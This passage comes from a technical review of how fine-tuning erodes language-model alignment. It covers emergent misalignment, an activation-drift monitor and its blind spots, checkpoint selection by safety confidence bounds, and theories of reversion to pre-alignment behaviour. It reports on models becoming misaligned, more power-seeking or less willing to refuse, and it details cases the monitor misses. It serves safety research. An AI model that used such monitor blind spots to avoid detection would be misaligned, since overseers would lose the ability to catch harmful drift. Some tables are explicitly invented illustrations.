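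Other experiments give less support to the idea that misalignment appears only after the model has learned the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew steadily as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run with both lower loss and better alignment than another. Some runs seemed to meet this standard in small tests, but their advantage shrank with more test answers, so most of it was noise.

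In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from misaligned teacher models. Its average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch and 33.5% after three, so stopping after the first epoch would have made little difference. Results also changed little for learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

"Overtrained" is also slightly misleading for runs that used each example only once. Checkpoints are therefore worth saving within the first epoch, every few steps if the run is short.

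### Monitoring a run through its activations

Sampling and judging answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Nghiem and colleagues instead track how the model's activations move during training. Before fine-tuning, they find a direction in activation space for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

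For each trait, they write five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite, and combine each with the same 30 questions. That gives 150 activation vectors on each side, read at the last token before the answer in one middle layer. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}.$$

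At checkpoint $k$, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model, averages their activations to get $\bar h^{(k)}$ and measures the drift along each trait:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t.$$

The monitor must be calibrated before its seven numbers can be used to estimate how misaligned the model is. For calibration, Nghiem and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four datasets, using three seeds per combination, for a total of 48 runs. They measured the rate of misaligned answers at 624 checkpoints and fitted a separate predictor of that rate for each model. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

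A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in final drift across the 48 runs. Moving along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Correlations between the trait directions could create such an axis artificially, but it remained dominant after correcting for them.

They then tested the monitor on three new datasets. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of each checkpoint's answers were misaligned.

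| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 4 of 217 | 5 of 251 |
| Drift along the main axis only | 41 | 12 |
| Training loss only | 102 | 40 |

All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the 6% line. But the result depends on the type of predictor. These figures come from a random forest. With the same seven traits, gradient boosting gave 29 false alarms and ridge regression missed 36 dangerous checkpoints.

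The monitor takes little compute, but it usually doesn't give early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

Large drift doesn't always mean that a model is badly misaligned. Two runs of the same Llama model drifted equally far along the main axis but had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%. An alarm based only on that drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints in long runs on harmless Alpaca data. Adding the number of training steps and the drift per step to the alarm's inputs removed almost all of these false alarms.

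Under full fine-tuning, the size of the drift almost immediately stops showing how far the misalignment has progressed. The drift levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, whereas with LoRA it grew for about 60 steps. From then on, early and late checkpoints have about the same drift. The misalignment also came early, with 382 of 468 checkpoints already above 6%. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs raised no false alarms on full fine-tuning runs but missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. For full fine-tuning, a developer would need new calibration runs and measurements within the first ten steps.

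Calibration doesn't always carry over to other models either. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the team recalibrated it on that model. The monitor also never fired on models that were misaligned before the run began. It predicts misaligned answers to ordinary questions, excluding refusals, so these tests don't show whether it would detect a model losing its refusals.

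### A worked checkpoint decision

A developer can use a monitor to decide when to test, but still has to choose a checkpoint. This table illustrates that choice with invented numbers. At each step, the tester measures task accuracy, and also measures $S$ by sampling one answer to each of 500 independent harmful prompts. The lower bound is a one-sided 95% confidence bound, calculated as $S$ minus 1.645 standard errors. The last column shows what the bound would be if 2,000 prompts gave the same scores.

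| Step | Task accuracy | $S$ | Standard error | Lower bound, 500 prompts | Lower bound, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.982 | 0.006 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.970 | 0.008 | 0.957 | 0.964 |
| 200 | 82% | 0.960 | 0.009 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 300 | 84% | 0.952 | 0.010 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| 400 | 85% | 0.930 | 0.011 | 0.911 | 0.921 |

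Suppose the developer decided before training that $S$ must be at least 0.95. The measured score at step 300 meets this requirement, but the true score there could easily be below 0.95. A developer who requires the lower bound to be at least 0.95 therefore has to choose step 100 and give up 8 points of accuracy. Testing with 2,000 prompts would make step 200 acceptable and recover 6 of those points with no further training.

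| Floor for $S$ | Measured score only | Lower bound, 500 prompts | Lower bound, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Step 400 | Step 300 | Step 300 |
| 0.95 | Step 300 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
| 0.97 | Step 100 | None | Step 50 |

With a floor of 0.97, no fine-tuned checkpoint passes the 500-prompt test. That could mean the training settings are too harsh or the test is too small, and the developer has to find out which before changing either. Lowering the floor after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

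Schreiber and Goldstein's rule reverses the burden of proof. With 500 prompts and the starting model as the comparison, it would choose step 100 from this table. With 100 prompts and the same rates, even the fall from 0.982 to 0.930 wouldn't be significant, so the rule would accept step 400.

Testing many checkpoints also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If six checkpoints all sit exactly at the floor and their errors are independent, that chance is about 26%. Testing them in order from the first and stopping at the first failure keeps it at 5%. This rule suits runs in which $S$ only falls, but it would stop too soon in a run that gets worse and then recovers, like those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The alternative is to pick a candidate from the whole run and retest it on fresh prompts.

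The floor can apply to more than an average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting the rate of safety regressions instead of adding an average safety loss to the training objective. In the example, a developer could also require that answers to no more than 1% of prompts become clearly less safe than at step 0. This limit guards against failures that a good average can hide, but checking it requires several answers per prompt.

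## Why models revert, and what re-alignment restores

A developer who releases a well-aligned checkpoint usually can't control what later users train it on. How much alignment survives depends partly on the model's training history, which users can't tell from its alignment score. Later training often seems to move a model back towards how it behaved before alignment. Researchers have tried to explain this by the size of the pretraining data, a persistent direction in the model's activations, and the curvature of the loss.

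### Elasticity and data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They start from the link between prediction and compression. A compression program can store a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 66.5% takes about 0.59 bits. The compressed length of a text is therefore the model's cross-entropy loss on it in bits, so training a model to predict a dataset also trains it to compress that dataset.

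Ji and colleagues treat pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning as one problem, in which a model of limited size has to compress all three datasets together. Their theorem shows that when the last dataset is small, fine-tuning on it changes how well the model compresses each of the other two, by an amount inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data.

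A shorter argument gives the same ratio. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of pretraining and alignment examples, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the average losses on them. A model trained on both at once minimizes $n_1L_1 + n_2L_2$. At the minimum, a small parameter change leaves this total the same to first order, so

$$n_1\,\Delta L_1 + n_2\,\Delta L_2 \approx 0, \qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -\frac{n_1}{n_2}\,\Delta L_1.$$

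With 10 million pretraining documents and 10,000 alignment examples, an update that improves the average pretraining loss by 0.0001 worsens the average alignment loss by 0.1. These changes go in opposite directions, but in the published theorem they go in the same direction. The paper also defines its normalized compression rate so that larger values mean better compression, then states the opposite, so the ratio between the changes is easier to trust than their signs.

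Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The larger dataset is like the stiffer spring, which stretches less than the softer one under the same force.

The compression argument's weak point is its assumption that the model learns all the datasets together, when developers train on them in sequence. An aligned model therefore sits near a minimum of the alignment loss, not of the weighted total. A small change to its parameters leaves the alignment loss the same to first order, so any damage comes from second-order terms, as in the theory of Springer and colleagues. A gradient step also uses only the current parameters and the new data, so the size of an old dataset can matter only through its effect on those parameters. The compression argument gives a reason to expect pretrained behaviour to last, but it doesn't predict how fast a real model loses its alignment.

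### Evidence for elasticity

Ji and colleagues first tested for resistance, their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saving each model one-third of the way through training, two-thirds of the way through, and at the end. They then had the saved models answer new prompts, and trained earlier models on later models' answers and vice versa.

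Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the lowest possible cross-entropy loss depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier models gave more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss even without resistance. Subtracting the entropy of the answers would leave the KL divergence, which is a fairer measure of how far the model had to move.

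In the second experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive or safe data started the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower.

The spring analogy fits the heavily trained models' faster fall but not their lower endpoint. If a fixed pull draws two models towards the same resting point, the one that starts further away should never overtake the other. Something else about the heavily trained models must have made them easier to reverse, perhaps a narrower range of answers.

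The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a stronger tendency to revert to pretrained behavior. But larger models may just have learned the opposing examples faster, and longer pretraining may make a model more sensitive to any update. Repeating the test with harmless data would help separate these explanations. All the models tested are now outdated, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

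### A direction that points back

In June 2026, Poppi and Lukas proposed a geometric explanation in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. They suppose that long early training establishes a dominant pattern of behaviour and that alignment moves the model only a short distance from it. Later fine-tuning then tends to move the model partway back, even when the data are harmless.

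They use the model's training history to define a reversion direction $v_{\text{rev}}$. If $\Delta h$ is the change in the model's activations since fine-tuning began, the measurement is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\Delta h, v_{\text{rev}}) = \frac{\Delta h \cdot v_{\text{rev}}}{\|\Delta h\|\,\|v_{\text{rev}}\|}.$$

The cosine between the movement and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update, reached 0.65 by step 20 and was unchanged at step 100. The square of the cosine gives the share of the squared movement that lies along that direction, which rose from 18% to 42%. The reversion direction therefore accounts for a large part of the squared movement, but less than half.

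In all 24 measurements, the cosine was higher than for 99% of random directions. This test is easy to pass, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, only about 1% have a cosine above 0.05. Directions taken from unrelated training runs would be a harder comparison, since different datasets can move a model's activations in similar ways.

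The intervention is better evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along $v_{\text{rev}}$, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss in task performance. The final cosine was −0.21, not zero, so the model had moved in the opposite direction, and some of the safety gain may come from that extra movement. Blocking an equally large component in another direction would show how much of the gain depends on $v_{\text{rev}}$.

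Poppi and Lukas don't claim that their direction is the only one that matters for safety, so their result is easier to reconcile with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no separate safety subspace in the weights. A direction can move a model back towards its earlier behaviour without being specific to safety.

### Why a small move can erase so much

The curvature account, from an ICML 2026 workshop paper, is about how easily further training erases what a model learned in fine-tuning. If an update of length 0.1 is perpendicular to the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, it raises that loss by 0.01 when the curvature in its direction is 2, and by 1 when the curvature is 200.

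Besides the growing second-order effects in Pythia-70M, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that curvature rose steadily with the share of fine-tuning data in the earlier training mix. The increase was specifically along the direction in which later training on pretraining data moved the model. This may help explain why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the result more durable.

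The experiment deliberately returned the model to pretraining data, so it doesn't explain why a mathematics dataset would move a model in that direction. The three accounts explain different things and could all be partly right.

| Account | What it tries to explain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Why pretrained behaviour outlasts alignment | Assumes that the model learns all the data together |
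| Reversion direction | Which way later fine-tuning moves the model | Most of the movement lies in other directions |
| Curvature | Why a small movement does so much damage | Doesn't explain the direction of movement |

A fall in $S$ alone doesn't show that a model has reverted, because any model that stops refusing resembles its base model in that one respect. Reversion is a good description if the model also goes back to rambling past the end of its answers, as many base models do. A model that complies in the style of the new dataset has instead learned new behavior. Researchers who want to show reversion should compare the model with its base model on features that neither the safety test nor the new data directly target.

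### Training a model forwards, backwards and forwards again

Huang and colleagues tested whether alignment and misalignment are both easy to reverse, and whether reversal removes the effects of the first training. They used the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which they first trained on Alpaca to follow instructions. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already showed signs of safety training.

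| Behaviour | First training | Reversal | Second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers to BeaverTails prompts | Unsafe answers | Safe answers |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful or incorrect advice | Correct advice | Harmful or incorrect advice |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |

The researchers also ran the sentiment experiment the other way round. Each stage used 8,192 examples. They updated all the parameters and repeated the runs with three seeds. The safe answers came from another model, Qwen3-8B, because the base models had learned inconsistently from BeaverTails' more varied human-written answers.

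Models trained to be safe soon returned to their original safety rate, and a few steps of training on correct advice removed most of the emergent misalignment. The speed of reversal didn't depend noticeably on how long the first training had lasted. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found faster falls after more alignment data. The experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples and Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps.

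Huang and colleagues attribute the quick return to the rebound force. But the reversal data taught the opposite behaviour, so a rapid change would be unsurprising even without a special tendency to revert. They also didn't measure the rebound or driving force directly.

### Narrow refusals wear off faster

Their formula for one gradient step predicts that a model with a narrow range of aligned answers should lose them faster. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama and Gemma with four sets of answers to the harmful prompts from the 2023 experiments. From narrowest to most varied, the answers were:

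- the same one-sentence refusal every time;
- one of ten short refusals;
- safe answers written by Qwen3-8B;
- those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic, technical or witty.

The narrower sets produced lower safety scores during the first training. When the team then trained the models on unsafe answers, those with narrower training also lost safety faster, even when they started from the same score. The same happened when the team trained the models on Alpaca instead.

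The advice to align with varied answers is reasonable, but the groups differed in more than variety. A fixed refusal is probably much shorter than an answer from Qwen, so the models in the varied groups also learned from more text. The cleanest comparison is between one short refusal and ten short refusals, because the answers are similar in length and content. The tests also used all the prompts the models had trained on, so they measure how well refusals last on familiar requests, not new ones.

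Another problem with using Alpaca as the unrelated dataset is that the models had already trained on it in the warm-up, just before alignment. Training on it again may have returned them to an earlier state unusually quickly. A harmless dataset that the models had never seen would be a better test of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Learning the same behaviour again

To test whether reversal leaves traces, Huang and colleagues needed models that had trained for different lengths of time but ended with the same score. They tested the reversal run every 128 steps to find where the score came close to its original value, then every step in that range. The chosen checkpoint had to score within 0.5 percentage points of the baseline for safety and sentiment, and within 3 points for misalignment.

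Starting from these matched checkpoints, models that had trained longer the first time learned the behaviour faster the second time. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and both directions of sentiment. Huang and colleagues call it the rehearsal priming effect. It also works against safety, since a model that had once become misaligned could relearn the bad behaviour in a few steps, even after correct advice had brought its measured misalignment back down.

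The matching is less precise than the tolerances suggest. A safety score near 50%, measured on 1,000 sampled answers, has a standard error of 1.6 points, about three times the allowed difference. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts, so a 3-point difference is little more than one answer. Testing many checkpoints and keeping the closest match will also select some that match by luck. Retesting the chosen checkpoints on new prompts would show how closely their true scores agree.

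The safety experiment appears to use the same prompts in every stage. If so, a model could relearn faster partly because it has memorized particular answers. A second round with new prompts would show whether the effect extends to refusals in general.

### Equal scores, different models

A model's score can return to its starting point while its preferences among individual answers remain changed. For a one-token answer, Huang and colleagues write a small change in the model's distribution as

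$$\Delta\pi = \Delta S\,(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-) + S\,\Delta\tilde\pi^+ + (1-S)\,\Delta\tilde\pi^-.$$

Only the first term changes the score. The other two move probability among aligned answers or among non-aligned answers, and later training can use those shifts.

Suppose two models each refuse a harmful prompt with probability 0.1. One has never had safety training and splits that probability evenly between two refusals. The other was once safe and still gives the first refusal 0.09 and the second 0.01. Both give two harmful answers a probability of 0.45 each. With an identity kernel and training data that always contain the first refusal, the formula for one gradient step gives these changes:

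| Model | $S$ before | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never safe | 0.1 | $+0.081\,\eta$ |
| Once safe | 0.1 | $+0.114\,\eta$ |

The once-safe model starts to recover 41% faster because the refusal in the data is the one it already prefers.

One such trace is the extra probability that Gemma still gave to its earlier safe answers after reversal. The next table shows how the average log-probability per token at the matched checkpoints varied with the length of the first training, for all the behaviours. Values are averaged over the three seeds.

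| First-stage answers | Original model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Harmful or incorrect advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The matched models never returned to the original values. The biggest gap is between the original model and the one with 128 steps, but part of it could come from the reversal stage, which the original model did not go through. Training on negative reviews also teaches a model how people write about films, which makes positive reviews more predictable. Running the reversal stage alone on the original model would show how much of the gap that stage causes.

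The differences among the trained models are better evidence of a lasting trace. In every seed, log-probability rose with the length of the first training for safe answers and both kinds of review, though the rise from 128 to 1,024 steps was only about 0.02 for the reviews. For bad advice, it showed no consistent order.

Huang and colleagues suggest that similar traces explain why small amounts of harmless, loosely related data can bring back knowledge that developers tried to remove from a model. They limit this explanation to knowledge that the model learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and to removal methods that change its token probabilities.

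### What re-alignment restores

Re-alignment can restore the score quickly. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only 10 safety examples after a short benign fine-tuning run. But a restored score doesn't show that the model has regained its other abilities, or that its refusals will persist after the next update.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four safety-aligned models. DPO was the most effective at restoring alignment, but it made the models less useful. The models also showed residual effects after several rounds of misalignment and re-alignment. A developer should therefore repeat the capability and over-refusal tests after re-alignment, as well as the safety test.

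Returning the whole model to its earlier state would also undo the useful training. The more targeted repair method of Bach et al. avoids this, but it is still unclear how durable the repaired behaviour is.

Huang and colleagues' three-stage experiments don't settle that question either, because they end with the second training. Faster relearning doesn't imply slower loss, since the same narrow distribution could make a refusal quick both to restore and to lose. A fourth stage could test this by applying the same harmless fine-tuning to the re-aligned models and to models aligned only once, with both groups starting from equal scores.

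### Testing how durable a score is

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no test based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify that it will stay aligned after a future update. A developer with access to the weights can at least try an update and see what happens:

1. Choose a small harmless dataset that isn't part of the model's known training history. Fix the optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and template.
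2. Measure $S$ on a set of harmful prompts that doesn't overlap with the update data.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model and measure $S$ again on the same prompts. Repeat this with several seeds and at least one other harmless dataset.
4. Do the same with a reference model whose score was similar at the start.
5. Report the changes in $S$ and in its log-odds, then discard the updated copies.

The settings should resemble those that later users are likely to choose. Results from a short LoRA update, for instance, may poorly predict the effects of full fine-tuning. Saving two or three checkpoints during the update also helps, because a model can stay aligned for 20 steps and lose its alignment by step 100. Training another copy on the model's own answers to the same harmless prompts, as Fraser and colleagues did, provides a control.

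The following invented results show why the tester needs both kinds of change:

| Model | $S$ before | $S$ after | Fall in $S$ | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2 points | 0.36 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 points | 1.56 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 4 points | 1.65 |

An ordinary safety test can't distinguish A from B before the update, but B loses far more alignment. With 500 independent prompts and one answer to each, the 13-point difference between their later scores has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, not counting variation between training runs. C's log-odds fell slightly more than B's and its unsafe answers became five times as common, although it looks fairly durable by the fall in $S$ alone. A second update of the same size could therefore do much more visible damage.

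A developer choosing between A and B for a product that customers will fine-tune should prefer A. If nobody will train the chosen model further, the two models' equal starting scores matter more than this difference. Passing the test is evidence only about updates similar to the ones tried, so the tester should repeat it when customers start using a new kind of data or a higher learning rate.
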